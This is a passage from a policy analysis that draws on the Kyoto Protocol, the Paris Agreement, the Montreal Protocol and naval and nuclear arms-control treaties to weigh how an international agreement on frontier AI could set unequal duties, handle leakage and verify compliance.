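There is also some evidence that countries made an effort to cut emissions. Climate Policy's *Kyoto Protocol Countries Achieved Full Compliance with Targets* (2016) describes an editorial that found emissions in the European Union and Japan were at least 20 percent below the central forecasts made after 1997. Meeting the targets cost the European Union less than 0.1 percent of GDP. But the 20 percent gap is a poor measure of what the treaty achieved, because the forecasters had not foreseen the financial crisis, and emissions in developed countries fell by 1.5 billion tonnes a year between 2007 and 2009.

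### How much the limits reduced emissions

Several economists have tried to estimate what the members would have emitted without Kyoto. Grunewald and Martinez-Zarzoso used data on 170 countries from 1992 to 2009. A simple comparison, allowing for income and population, suggested that binding limits had reduced carbon dioxide emissions by almost a fifth. But countries whose emissions were growing slowly were more likely to accept limits. So they matched each country that had a limit with a similar one that did not, and compared how their emissions changed over time. The estimate fell to 10 percent, and to 7 percent after a further statistical adjustment. They regard 7 percent as the most reliable figure, but acknowledge that rich countries might have cut emissions without the treaty.

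Maamoun's *The Kyoto protocol* (2019) also estimates the effect at about 7 percent, using an artificial comparison country built from several real ones. In Climate Foresight's interview *Yes, it was a success*, she gives the example of a synthetic Germany, an average of countries without Kyoto limits, weighted to resemble Germany in income, industry and population. The treaty's estimated effect is the difference between the real and synthetic countries' emissions.

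Almer and Winkler (2015) argue in *Analysing the Effectiveness of International Environmental Policies* that the earlier estimates of 7 to 10 percent are spurious. Emissions in developing countries were already rising faster before Kyoto, so a difference between the two groups may reflect that older trend rather than the treaty. They built synthetic versions of 15 large Western emitters, first from developing countries and then from American states, whose emissions had tracked Europe's much more closely. They found no lasting, statistically significant effect in any of the 15. The same method did detect the fall in Poland's emissions after the Soviet collapse, so it can pick up a large change.

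An effect of 7 percent would be hard to detect in one country at a time, and Maamoun argues that Kyoto was a collective agreement whose members should be studied together. But almost every country that resembles Germany or Japan also had an emissions limit, so all these studies rely on imperfect comparisons. It is plausible, but far from certain, that Kyoto reduced emissions by a few percent.

Even a 7 percent cut would be small next to the growth in emissions elsewhere. The 36 countries emitted 9.7 billion tonnes of greenhouse gases in 1997, so a 7 percent cut would be about 0.7 billion tonnes a year. China's annual carbon dioxide emissions alone rose by 2.3 billion tonnes between 1997 and 2005.

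### Emissions that moved elsewhere

A limit in one country can also push production and its emissions into a country without one. Economists call this carbon leakage. To measure it, Aichele and Felbermayr (2012), in *Kyoto and the carbon footprint of nations*, calculated carbon footprints for 40 countries from 1995 to 2007. A country's footprint is its domestic emissions, plus the emissions from making its imports, minus those from making its exports. If a steelworks moves from Germany to China and Germany imports the steel, Germany's domestic emissions fall but its footprint does not.

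Aichele and Felbermayr found that binding Kyoto limits lowered countries' domestic emissions by about 7 percent but did not change their carbon footprints, which count emissions from the goods they consume, including imports. The ratio of imported to domestic emissions rose by about 14 percentage points. They conclude that Kyoto had at best no effect on world emissions.

That conclusion depends heavily on how they isolated the treaty's effect. They relied on the fact that countries that joined the International Criminal Court were also more likely to accept Kyoto limits, an approach that is valid only if joining the court is otherwise unrelated to emissions. Grunewald and Martinez-Zarzoso call this approach arguably weak. European countries joined the court and accepted Kyoto limits, but they also differ from the United States and China in many other ways that could affect trade and energy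 use.

A companion paper, Aichele and Felbermayr's *Kyoto and Carbon Leakage* (2011), avoids the assumption about the court by looking at trade between pairs of countries. When the importer had a limit and the exporter had none, the carbon in the traded goods was about 8 percent higher than it would otherwise have been. The effect was strongest in industries such as metals and paper. The overall estimate fell to about 3 percent without China and the former communist countries, and to 2 percent under a different statistical method. This is good evidence that some leakage occurred, but it cannot show what share of the savings the leakage cancelled.

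Morel and Shishlov's figures also suggest some leakage. Outside the former communist countries, the carbon dioxide emissions caused by members' consumption rose by 5.9 percent between 1990 and 2011. But these countries' industrial output grew by 2.9 percent from 1990 to 2010, while industry's direct emissions fell by about a fifth. Since output grew, their factories had not simply moved abroad, although the dirtier kinds of production may have.

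Leakage is a particular danger when a treaty exempts a large economy altogether. A country with a lenient limit can still attract factories, but only until it reaches the limit. Leakage would also be a danger for AI if a treaty restricted training in the United States and China but developers could rent data centres in a third country.

### Unequal duties or an unchangeable list?

The record within Annex B does not support the common criticism that Kyoto failed because its duties were unequal. Targets ranged from a 28 percent cut for Luxembourg to a 27 percent increase for Portugal, and every country that stayed in the protocol complied. The serious damage came from exempting other countries from targets entirely, which gave the US Senate its main objection and left the fastest-growing emitters without any limit.

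That line might have mattered less if countries had crossed it as they grew richer. Moving from a class with lighter duties to one with heavier duties is called graduation, and the climate treaties had no rule for it. Mexico joined the OECD in 1994 and South Korea in 1996, but neither moved to Annex I. The countries added to Annex I were mostly small European states, such as Slovenia, Monaco and Malta.

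Even countries that wanted targets had trouble getting them. A draft of the Kyoto Protocol contained an article that would have let developing countries take on targets voluntarily, but China, India and others objected, and the negotiators deleted it on the last night. Belarus, which was in Annex I but had no Kyoto target, asked for one, and in 2006 the parties adopted an amendment to give it an 8 percent cut. The amendment needed ratification by three-quarters of all parties and never took effect. Some governments worried that a target for Belarus would only create more surplus emission allowances, known as "hot air".

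China's emissions rose from about 2.9 tonnes of carbon dioxide per person in 1997 to about 4.5 in 2005. If Kyoto had instead set a limit for any country that passed four tonnes per person, roughly the world average in 1997, China would have had a limit before the first commitment period began in 2008. This would have partly met the Senate's demand. But China would have foreseen it, and a government that refused to let other countries volunteer for limits would have been very unlikely to accept an automatic one for itself. A graduation rule has to give the countries that expect to graduate enough reason to join.

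The fixed list was therefore partly needed to get developing countries to take part. Exempting them from every kind of limit at the start was the more avoidable mistake. A generous limit on the growth of emissions would have placed little burden on China in 1997, and it would have given later negotiators a figure to tighten. Once exempt, these countries had a reason to defend the exemption and could block any change.

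The countries with targets could still leave, and several did. Canada's withdrawal took effect in December 2012. Japan, Russia and New Zealand refused targets for a second period, from 2013 to 2020, and Japan objected in particular that the largest emitters had none. The remaining countries adopted the second set of targets in the Doha Amendment of 2012, which aimed for an 18 percent cut from 1990 levels. The amendment took effect on 31 December 2020, the last day of the period it covered.

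The departures also weakened enforcement. A country that exceeded its first emissions budget was supposed to have the excess, plus a 30 percent penalty, deducted from its budget for the next period, but a country that took no second target had no next budget.

A treaty that named the United States as the leader in AI and China as the follower would become outdated faster than Annex I did, because China could overtake the United States within a few years. It would be safer to tie the heavier duty to something measurable, such as the compute a country holds, and to agree in advance how often to measure it. But the follower would have to accept that rule while it still expected to catch up, and the Kyoto negotiators failed to secure that kind of agreement.

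### How Paris replaced the lists

In November 2014 the United States and China jointly announced climate targets. The United States intended to cut its emissions by 26 to 28 percent from 2005 levels by 2025. China intended its carbon dioxide emissions to peak around 2030 and to raise the share of non-fossil energy to about 20 percent. The targets differed in amount, date and kind, and each government chose its own. The two governments also added the words "in light of different national circumstances" to the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities.

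The Paris Agreement of 2015 extended this approach to every country. Each party must prepare a national target, called a nationally determined contribution, report on its progress and submit a new target every five years. Each new target should go further than the last and reflect the country's highest possible ambition. The agreement still refers to developed and developing countries, but it does not define them or use the 1992 annexes to set their duties on emissions. Developed countries must still provide finance, while the agreement encourages others to do so. All parties report under one system, with flexibility for developing countries that lack the capacity to meet every requirement.

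The Paris Agreement's procedural duties are legally binding, but a country does not break the agreement merely by missing its target. In *Kyoto Protocol was not failure* (2025), AirClim regrets the loss of Kyoto's binding budgets. It also notes that most Paris targets cover emissions in a single year, such as 2030, whereas Kyoto limited the total over several years. Under a single-year target, a country can emit freely until shortly before the deadline.

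One word in the final draft of the Paris Agreement nearly kept the United States out. Article 4.4 stated that developed countries "shall" continue taking the lead by adopting economy-wide targets for absolute emissions cuts, while developing countries "should" increase their efforts. American officials believed that "shall" would create a new legal duty and that they would have to send the agreement to the Senate, where it would fail. On the last day they insisted on "should" for both groups. The secretariat read out the change in a list of technical corrections, and the conference adopted the text minutes later, although Nicaragua objected.

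The edit left developed and developing countries with different expectations that had the same legal force. It let President Obama join by executive action, but it also meant a later president could leave without asking the Senate.

Letting countries choose their own duties got China to adopt targets, which the fixed list could not do. In September 2025 President Xi Jinping announced that China would cut its greenhouse gas emissions by 7 to 10 percent from their peak by 2035, its first promise of an absolute reduction across the economy. Many analysts considered the figure low. A government that picks its own target does not have to pick a demanding one, and the other parties cannot make their own cuts conditional on a better offer.

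The results since 2015 are mixed. *The Paris Agreement is working but not well enough* (2025), a statistical study from the University of Washington, finds that the world's carbon dioxide emissions per unit of economic output have been falling by 3.1 percent a year, compared with 1.1 percent before the agreement. Total emissions still rose because the world economy grew faster than expected. The study cannot establish how much of the improvement is due to Paris, because solar panels and batteries became much cheaper over the same years.

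### The 2025 advisory opinion and the American withdrawal

In its July 2025 advisory opinion, requested by the United Nations General Assembly, the International Court of Justice treated common but differentiated responsibilities as a guide to interpreting the climate treaties as a whole. In the Court's view, the added words about national circumstances left the core of the principle intact but reflect the fact that a state's status as developed or developing "is not static". That status depends on an assessment of the state's current circumstances.

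The Court observed that some states have developed considerably since 1992, and that some of these now emit a great deal and have the means to do more about it. It named no countries, but the description fits China well. The opinion does not change the lists, and advisory opinions do not bind states. But it makes it harder for a government to argue that the 1992 annexes determine its obligations today.

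The Paris Agreement lets each state choose its own target, but the Court also said that states must exercise due diligence in choosing it, and that the standard is stricter for states with greater means and larger past emissions. The Court added that states outside the climate treaties still have duties under customary international law, the rules that bind states through general practice.

The United States left the Paris Agreement in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026. Explaining the first withdrawal in 2017, President Trump complained that the agreement let China increase its emissions for years while restricting the United States. But each country had chosen its own target, and neither target was binding. A government can therefore reject an agreement as unfair even when it set its own target.

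In January 2026 Trump also ordered the United States to withdraw from the 1992 convention itself. Withdrawal takes effect a year after formal notice, so the United States remains a party until at least January 2027. Once it leaves, a future president could not rejoin the Paris Agreement without also rejoining the convention, because only parties to the convention can belong to the agreement. The Senate consented to the convention in 1992, and American lawyers disagree about whether a president could rely on that consent to rejoin or would need a new two-thirds vote.

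## Same end point, later dates and paid costs: the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol, which governments adopted in 1987 to protect the ozone layer, set a deadline for developing countries, whereas Kyoto later exempted them. Industrialised countries cut ozone-depleting substances first, and developing countries followed about a decade later. From 1990, industrialised countries also paid developing countries' extra costs. The Montreal Protocol now has 198 parties, which have phased out 99.5 percent of these substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the United Nations office that administers it.

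The first limits covered halons, used in fire extinguishers, and chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. The limits apply to production and to consumption, which the treaty defines as production plus imports minus exports. Governments can therefore count chemicals at factories and ports instead of measuring leaks from each refrigerator.

### The ten-year delay

The Ozone Secretariat's *Article 5* gives the original rule for developing countries. A country could put off each limit by ten years if it used less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled substances per person per year, and it had to stay below that figure during the delay. At the time, Americans used more than a kilogram each per year.

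In a populous country, a limit of 0.3 kilograms per person still allowed a large total. China had about 1.1 billion people, so the rule would have let it use 330,000 tonnes a year. India, with about 800 million, could have used 240,000. Together, the two limits equalled roughly half of what the world used in 1986.

The main CFCs show how the delay worked after the parties had tightened the schedule.

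| Step | Developed countries | Developing countries |
|---|---|---|
| Base level | 1986 | Average of 1995–97 |
| Freeze | July 1989 | July 1999 |
| Intermediate cuts | 75% by 1994 | 50% by 2005, 85% by 2007 |
| Complete phase-out | 1996 | 2010 |

The final deadlines are 14 years apart because the parties later moved the developed countries' deadline from 2000 to 1996 but kept the developing countries' deadline at 2010.

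Many companies first replaced CFCs with hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which do less damage to the ozone layer. Developed countries had to stop using HCFCs by 2020, apart from small amounts for servicing old equipment, and developing countries have until 2030. The Environmental Investigation Agency's *EIA Briefing to the 97th Meeting of the Executive Committee* (2025) reports that 147 developing countries used 12,857 tonnes, weighted by harm to the ozone layer, in the latest year. They were ahead of schedule but still had to cut their use to 11,635 tonnes in 2025, 67.5 percent below their base level.

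The threshold of 0.3 kilograms measured a country's use of CFCs and halons, not its wealth. A country that complied used less of them every year, so economic growth could not push it over the threshold and into the developed group. Countries have moved to that group only by asking to.

### The London bargain and the Multilateral Fund

The delay did not persuade China or India to join in 1987. Both argued that rich countries had caused the damage and that Western companies controlled the substitutes. At a meeting in London in June 1990, the parties agreed to phase out CFCs completely and created the Multilateral Fund to pay developing countries' costs. They gave it $160 million for its first three years and promised up to $80 million more if other countries joined, with China and India in mind. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. President George H. W. Bush's administration had opposed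 a new fund until shortly before the meeting, partly because it feared a precedent for climate change. It agreed on the understanding that the fund would set no precedent.

The London amendment also gave developing countries some protection against donors who failed to pay. It states that their ability to comply will depend on the money and technology they receive. If a developing country has done everything practicable and still cannot comply because the help was inadequate, it can notify the secretariat. The other parties must then consider at their next meeting what to do, and cannot start a non-compliance case against it in the meantime. In the worked model, the state that did the work first had no assurance that the other would pay. This clause does not force donors to pay, but it makes the recipient's duty easier to suspend if the money stops.

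The fund pays "agreed incremental costs", the costs that compliance adds to what a country would have spent anyway. If a refrigerator factory was going to replace its production line for $2 million, and a line that works without CFCs costs $3 million, the incremental cost is $1 million. If a company from a developed country owns 15 percent of the factory, the fund pays $850,000. A country that receives its full incremental cost is no worse off for complying, and it also benefits from the protection of the ozone layer. This satisfies the participation condition without much bargaining over what the country deserves.

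Seven developing and seven developed countries sit on the committee that approves the spending. If they cannot reach consensus, a decision needs two-thirds of the votes, including a majority within each group. This means neither donors nor recipients can decide alone what counts as an incremental cost.

Donors pledged $240 million for 1991–93 and between $400 million and $500 million for each three-year period from then until 2023. For 2024–26 the parties agreed on a record budget of $965 million. Only about $526 million of that was new money, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 22–27 October 2023* (2023), and most of the rest came from the previous period.

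The latest round went less well for the recipients. The treaty's technical panel estimated that developing countries would need between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion for 2027–29, as allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reported during the November talks. The parties settled on $695 million, of which $360 million is new. EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026) reports that many delegates thought this fell short of the need. Donors had already disputed the panel's method in July. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026) records their complaint that the panel calculated the cost of cuts from the maximum countries could use rather than what they actually used, and that earlier overestimates had left the fund with a lot of unspent money.

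It is also unclear how firmly donors are obliged to pay. In 2023 Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan said that contributions were voluntary, and the other parties agreed to delete a paragraph about such countries' unpaid contributions.

### Trade with countries outside the treaty

Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members within a year of the treaty's entry into force, and to stop exporting CFCs to them by 1993. They later banned imports of products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators and air conditioners. Under these rules, which Kyoto lacked, a company could not escape the limits by moving its factory to a non-member country, because it would lose its customers in the member states.

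The ban also had an exception for countries that kept to the limits without joining. Under the 1987 text, which East Germany printed in the Gesetzblatt der DDR (1989), members could import from such a country if they found it in full compliance and it had submitted its data. Taiwan could not become a party but followed the limits anyway, partly to avoid losing trade.

The parties can also restrict trade with a member. In November 2025 they suspended North Korea's right to trade in HCFCs with other parties, the first time they had done this to any party.

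### The Kigali Amendment

Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) replaced both CFCs and HCFCs in many refrigerators and air conditioners. They do not damage the ozone layer, but they are powerful greenhouse gases, so in 2016 the parties met in Kigali, Rwanda, and agreed to reduce them as well. Developing countries disagreed about when their limits should start. Down To Earth, an Indian environmental magazine, reported during the talks that China would probably lead one group and other large users would join a second. The final agreement has four groups.

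| Group | Years used for baseline | First limit | Final cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most developed countries | 2011–13 | 10% cut in 2019 | 85% in 2036 |
| Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | 2011–13 | 5% cut in 2020 | 85% in 2036 |
| Most developing countries, including China | 2020–22 | Freeze in 2024 | 80% in 2045 |
| India, Pakistan, Iran, Iraq and six Gulf states | 2024–26 | Freeze in 2028 | 85% in 2047 |

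The last group consists of hot countries, where some of the alternatives work less well. Each baseline also includes part of a country's old HCFC allowance, to leave room for companies that were still switching. This addition is 15 percent for most developed countries and 65 percent for developing countries (UK government, 2024).

The parties to Kigali have slightly different end points, because each country may keep using HFCs at 15 or 20 percent of its baseline indefinitely. A country with a generous baseline therefore keeps that advantage. The choice of base years made no difference for CFCs after 2010, since the final limit was zero for everyone.

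By October 2026, 175 parties had ratified the amendment and almost all had met their first targets, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026). World consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023. In developing countries it began to fall that year, before any of their limits applied. That is encouraging, but some of the fall may reflect the end of companies' incentive to produce and buy as much as they could through 2022, the last baseline year for most of these countries.

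The base years caused the opposite problem for some smaller countries. The pandemic had reduced their HFC use so much in 2020–22 that they expected to exceed their 2024 limits. In 2023 the parties agreed to defer compliance questions for eight of them.

### The Senate's vote and China's status

In 1997 the US Senate opposed any climate treaty that set no limits for developing countries. The Kigali Amendment set limits for China, but gave it nine more years than the United States to reach its final cut. On 21 September 2022 the Senate approved the amendment by 69 votes to 27, five more than it needed.

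The speeches in the Congressional Record (2022) suggest why. Senator Robert Menendez argued that American companies led in the alternatives to HFCs and would lose export markets if the United States stayed out, since Kigali will restrict trade with non-parties from 2033. Senator Shelley Moore Capito pointed out that a 2020 law already required the same 85 percent cut by 2036. If the United States had rejected the treaty, American companies would still have had to make the cut, but without the export benefits.

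Opponents objected to the terms China received. The Office of Senator Lee's *The Kigali Amendment Places America at a Competitive Disadvantage* criticized the extra decade given to China and China's access to a fund whose largest contributor was the United States. The Office of Senator Sullivan (2022) said that China had received nearly $1.4 billion from the fund over the years and that the United States had contributed nearly $1 billion.

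Before the final vote, the Senate voted 96–0 to add a declaration that China "is not a developing country" and that international organisations should not treat it as one. It also required the secretary of state to propose, before the parties' 2023 meeting, that China be removed from the protocol's list of developing countries. Senators Sullivan, Barrasso and Lee had earlier wanted to make approval depend on the removal itself. That would have let China and its supporters keep the United States out of the amendment by blocking the removal, whereas the government could make a proposal without their agreement.

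The United States ratified the amendment in October 2022 and made the proposal. When the parties met in Nairobi a year later, China asked them to delete it from the agenda and called it an attempt to politicise the treaty. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 23 October 2023* (2023) lists the reactions. Russia, Brazil and Guinea-Bissau said that only a country itself could ask to be reclassified. Australia and Canada supported keeping the item, on procedural grounds. Japan thought the funding rules should take account of countries' economic development. No party had ever nominated another for reclassification, and some delegates worried about how the proposal would affect common but differentiated responsibilities in other treaties.

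The meeting left the item in brackets, pending informal talks, and most participants expected not to discuss it again for a long time. China has kept its status, and in July 2026 it was still arguing, alongside Indonesia, Türkiye and Lebanon, for a fund that matched developing countries' needs.

The declaration therefore changed nothing for China, but it may have helped the treaty pass the Senate. It let every senator present vote against China's status before 69 of them accepted a treaty that preserved that status.

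### The illegal CFC-11 from eastern China

CFC-11 is a gas once used to make insulating foam. Countries had reported almost no production since 2006, and the ban had covered every party since 2010. In May 2018 a team led by Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration reported that the concentration of CFC-11 in the air was falling much more slowly than expected. Annual emissions had risen by about a quarter after 2012, and the measurements suggested that the increase came from eastern Asia.

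The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then contacted foam companies in China. Eighteen of them, in ten provinces, admitted to using CFC-11, mainly because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives. In 2019 a second scientific team, led by Matthew Rigby, used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan to trace the new emissions. Eastern China emitted about 7,000 tonnes a year more in 2014–17 than in 2008–12, mostly from around Shandong and Hebei provinces. This accounted for at least 40 to 60 percent of the global increase.

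China's government inspected foam makers, destroyed illegal production equipment and prosecuted some of the people involved. By 2019 emissions from eastern China had returned to their pre-2013 level, and world emissions were about 18,000 tonnes a year below their 2014–17 average.

The fund had paid China to close its CFC factories, and China closed them. But the payments covered known plants and could not stop someone from building a new one when the banned product was cheaper. The new plants went unreported because each government reports its own production, and these producers were hiding from their government.

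Scientists detected them through atmospheric measurements, but only after about five years. Locating them was partly luck, because the stations in South Korea and Japan happened to lie downwind of eastern China. Large parts of the world have no such station, which is one reason scientists could not locate the rest of the increase.

The gaps remain. In November 2026 the parties again failed to agree on new monitoring stations, and potential host countries were worried about legal liability and control of their data. Measurements still show more HFC-23, a potent greenhouse gas and a by-product of making an HCFC, than countries report. The Environmental Investigation Agency warns that developing countries have produced more HCFCs than they consumed every year since 2014. The excess adds up to 1.7 years of supply at the 2025 limit.

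An AI treaty could not rely on this kind of check, because a secret training run releases nothing into the air that a neighbouring country could identify as a breach.

### Why the protocol worked

Self-interest explains much of the rich countries' willingness to act. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the original protocol would cost the United States about $21 billion up to 2075 and bring it more than $3.5 trillion in benefits, mainly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. It estimated benefits of over $1.3 trillion even if the United States acted alone. A country that gains this much from its own cuts does not need much from a treaty to make them, and can afford to pay others to cut as well.

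Costs stayed low because substitutes for CFCs arrived quickly. Methyl bromide, a pesticide that the protocol also controls, was harder to replace. Developed countries were supposed to stop using it by 2005, apart from a few exempted uses, but American strawberry and tomato growers lacked good alternatives. That year the United States obtained exemptions for more than a third of its 1991 consumption, and it needed exemptions for crops until 2016. The treaty and the country were the same as for CFCs, so this is good evidence that substitutes mattered a great deal. Nobody has a substitute for frontier AI that offers the same commercial and military benefits without the dangers.

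The small number of producers also helped. A few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs in the 1980s, and DuPont alone made about a quarter. These companies were well placed to sell the replacements, so a worldwide ban would open a new market for them. But having few legal producers gives lasting control only if it is hard for new ones to start, and it evidently wasn't hard for the illegal producers in Shandong and Hebei. Advanced chips are far harder to make in secret than CFC-11.

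The best evidence that payment mattered comes from China and India. The original 1987 treaty offered them a ten-year delay and threatened them with trade restrictions, but they stayed out. They joined after the 1990 London meeting added money. Russia's experience also supports this. As a developed country under the protocol, it had to stop producing CFCs by 1996 and was not eligible for money from the Multilateral Fund. It missed the deadline and closed its plants in 2000, after foreign donors agreed to help pay.

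The effect of the trade restrictions is harder to judge because nearly every country joined, so members hardly had to use them. The economist Scott Barrett gives the restrictions much of the credit for countries joining. As more countries joined, those outside the treaty stood to lose more of their export market. The restrictions also protected members' own industries, which made the threat of using them believable. South Korea, which exported refrigerators and cars, had good reason to take that threat seriously. The restrictions probably also made China and India more willing to accept the money, so the effects of the restrictions and the money are difficult to separate.

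The later deadline alone did not attract China and India. But it let their factories convert after substitutes had become cheaper, which also reduced what donors had to pay. And because every country had a deadline, the negotiators, unlike those in the climate talks, never had to persuade an exempt country to accept its first limit.

A delay is a much larger concession when the restricted activity brings military power. When China kept using CFCs after 1996, American companies lost at most some sales. If a treaty held the United States at its current level of AI but gave China ten years before the same limit applied, China could overtake the United States long before the ten years ended.

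## Unequal limits between rivals: naval and nuclear arms control

Arms control is the closest precedent for a treaty on frontier AI between the United States and China, because it involves rivals who care about their relative strength. If a treaty lets a rival keep more battleships or missiles, the difference could decide a war. Negotiators therefore study the gap between the two limits as closely as their own side's limit.

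Governments have handled gaps between their arsenals in several ways. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 set a ratio between fleets. SALT I, a Soviet-American agreement of 1972, froze the gap roughly where it stood. The INF Treaty of 1987 closed the gap by making the side with more missiles destroy more of them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 let five states keep nuclear weapons and barred all its other members from having any.

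### The Washington ratio

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were all building battleships they could barely afford. When they met in Washington in November 1921, the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened the conference by offering to scrap 30 capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers), finished or under construction, totaling about 846,000 tons. He asked Japan to give up about 449,000 tons.

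The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of capital ships each and Japan 315,000, a ratio of 5:5:3. It allowed France and Italy 175,000 tons each.

Japan had asked for 70 percent of the American figure instead of 60. Its planners believed a fleet crossing the Pacific to attack would need to be about one and a half times as strong as the defending fleet. A 70 percent limit would make the American fleet 1.43 times as strong as Japan's, just below that threshold, while a 60 percent limit would make it 1.67 times as strong.

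Japan accepted 60 percent partly because the Americans and British promised not to turn their Pacific island possessions into naval bases for use against it, as the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* recounts. The promise covered Guam and the Philippines but not Hawaii or Singapore, so an American fleet would have to fight thousands of kilometres from its nearest major base. The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* argues that this left Japan dominant in the western Pacific despite its smaller fleet. Hughes gave up little by making the promise, because he expected Congress to refuse to fund such bases anyway.

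Japan was also spending about a third of its national budget on the navy, and the United States had a far larger economy. Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister who led the delegation, concluded that Japan would fall further behind in an unrestricted race. The 60 percent limit met the participation condition because it was better for Japan than the result of that race.

Hughes also had the advantage of knowing that the Japanese delegation had permission to settle for 60 percent, because American codebreakers were reading Tokyo's telegrams to it. Harstad's model predicts delay when each side hides how little it would accept, but Japan had failed to hide this.

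Much of the Japanese public welcomed the savings, but the treaty split the navy. Katō Kanji, the delegation's chief naval adviser, reportedly shouted that war with America had begun that day. He and his allies, whom historians call the fleet faction, saw the ratio as both a military danger and a mark of inferior rank.

A second treaty, negotiated in London in 1930, added limits on smaller warships. It allowed Japan equality with the United States in submarines and about 70 percent of the American tonnage in cruisers and destroyers combined, but only 60 percent in heavy cruisers. Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi ratified the treaty over the naval staff's objections. A nationalist shot Hamaguchi that November, and he died the following year. The fleet faction then forced many of the treaty's supporters out of senior posts.

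In 1934 Japan proposed replacing the ratios with a single upper limit for all the navies. The United States and Britain refused, since they had several oceans to defend and Japan could keep its whole fleet in one. On 29 December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would end the Washington treaty. A party had to give two years' notice but no reason, as Finke (2026) explains in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, a study of how such agreements end. The treaty expired for all five powers at the end of 1936, the earliest date it allowed.

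The ratio was only one cause. Japan had occupied Manchuria in 1931 and announced in 1933 that it was leaving the League of Nations. A government intent on expansion might have abandoned an equal treaty too. But the ratio gave the fleet faction a grievance that was easy to explain, and more generous terms in 1930 did not remove it.

Japan left the treaty but did not gain naval parity with the United States, whose Congress authorised more than 1.3 million tons of new warships in a single act in 1940. Katō Tomosaburō had been right that the ratio restrained the United States more than Japan, although this was hard to see while the Americans were building less than the treaty allowed.

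Equal limits caused resentment as well. France, which had Atlantic and Mediterranean coasts and a large overseas empire, disliked having the same allowance as Italy. In 1930 it refused to extend that equality to smaller ships, and neither country accepted the main limits in the London treaty.

### SALT I and the demand for equal numbers

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks produced an interim agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union in May 1972. For five years, neither country could start building new launchers for long-range land-based missiles, and each had a ceiling on its submarine missile launchers. The agreement allowed the Soviet Union more launchers of both kinds.

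| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based launchers | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| Submarine launchers (maximum) | 710 | 950 |
| Missile submarines (maximum) | 44 | 62 |
| Highest possible total of launchers | 1,710 | 2,358 |

The last row is lower than the sum of the first two because a side could reach its submarine maximum only by retiring older missiles.

President Nixon's administration accepted these figures because they covered only part of the balance. The agreement left out bombers, of which the United States had about three times as many, and did not limit the number of warheads per missile. The United States was already fitting several warheads to each missile, and in total it had about twice as many warheads as the Soviet Union. It also had no plans to build more launchers during those five years, while the Soviet Union was adding them quickly. The freeze therefore prevented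 more Soviet construction than American, even though it gave the Soviet Union the higher limit.

Senator Henry Jackson objected that America's lead in warheads would be temporary, because the Soviet Union had bigger missiles and would learn to put several warheads on each. In September 1972 the Senate voted 56 to 35 to adopt his amendment, which asked the president to seek a future treaty that would not limit the United States to lower levels of intercontinental forces than the Soviet Union. Jackson was right about the technology, as the Soviet Union began deploying missiles with multiple warheads within about three years.

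Every later treaty on the two countries' long-range nuclear forces gave both the same numerical limits. In 1974 President Ford and Leonid Brezhnev agreed to limit each side to a combined 2,400 missile launchers and bombers. SALT II, which President Carter and Brezhnev signed in 1979, would have lowered this to 2,250. New START, signed in 2010, allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads.

At first, the two governments could agree on equal limits only by setting them high. When they signed SALT II, the United States had 2,283 launchers and bombers and the Soviet Union had 2,504, so the final limit of 2,250 required the United States to cut only 33 and the Soviet Union 254. This was close to imposing the same minimal duty on both sides, set at a level the side with more weapons would accept. Much deeper cuts came only in the 1990s, after the Cold War ended.

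The SALT episode suggests that a treaty is hard to defend politically when it offsets an advantage in one area with a disadvantage in another. The administration had a reasonable case that the whole package was balanced, but that case relied on warhead counts and forecasts of Soviet technology, whereas Jackson could point to the limits of 2,358 missile launchers for the Soviet Union and 1,710 for the United States. A compute treaty that gave China more chips because American chips were better would be open to the same attack.

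### Unequal cuts to zero: the INF Treaty

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. President Reagan proposed an early version in 1981, when the Soviet Union had hundreds of such missiles in place and the United States had none in Europe. Soviet leaders saw no reason to disarm without getting a concession in return. In late 1983 the United States began stationing its own missiles in Western Europe, which it could then offer to give up.

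By mid-1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed about 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. The gap in warheads was even wider, because the main Soviet missile, the SS-20, carried three.

Mikhail Gorbachev could accept giving up more than twice as many missiles as the 846 the United States removed because the missiles did not threaten the two countries equally. The American Pershing II could hit targets in the western Soviet Union from West Germany within about ten minutes. The Soviet missiles threatened America's allies but could not reach most of the United States. Gorbachev also wanted to spend less on weapons and improve relations with the West.

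Setting the limit at zero had practical advantages. Nobody had to defend a ratio, and any missile that inspectors found after the deadline was a violation. Each side could inspect the other's sites for 13 years. The Senate approved the treaty by 93 votes to 5, and its terms easily met Jackson's demand for equality.

The treaty's exclusions were less symmetrical. It did not limit missiles on ships and aircraft, where the United States was stronger, or British and French missiles, which Soviet negotiators had long wanted to count.

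The treaty also did not bind China, which became a problem as China built more missiles of the banned type. In 2017 Admiral Harry Harris, the American commander in the Pacific, told Congress that about 95 percent of China's missile force would violate the treaty if China were a member. Russia had complained since the mid-2000s that the treaty restricted Russia but not China. It later developed the 9M729 missile, which the United States said broke the treaty, and the United States withdrew in 2019. Zhao (2020), in *Opportunities for Nuclear Arms Control Engagement With China*, argues that China contributed to this outcome by standing aside, because addressing Russia's complaint would have given Moscow one less reason to build the missile.

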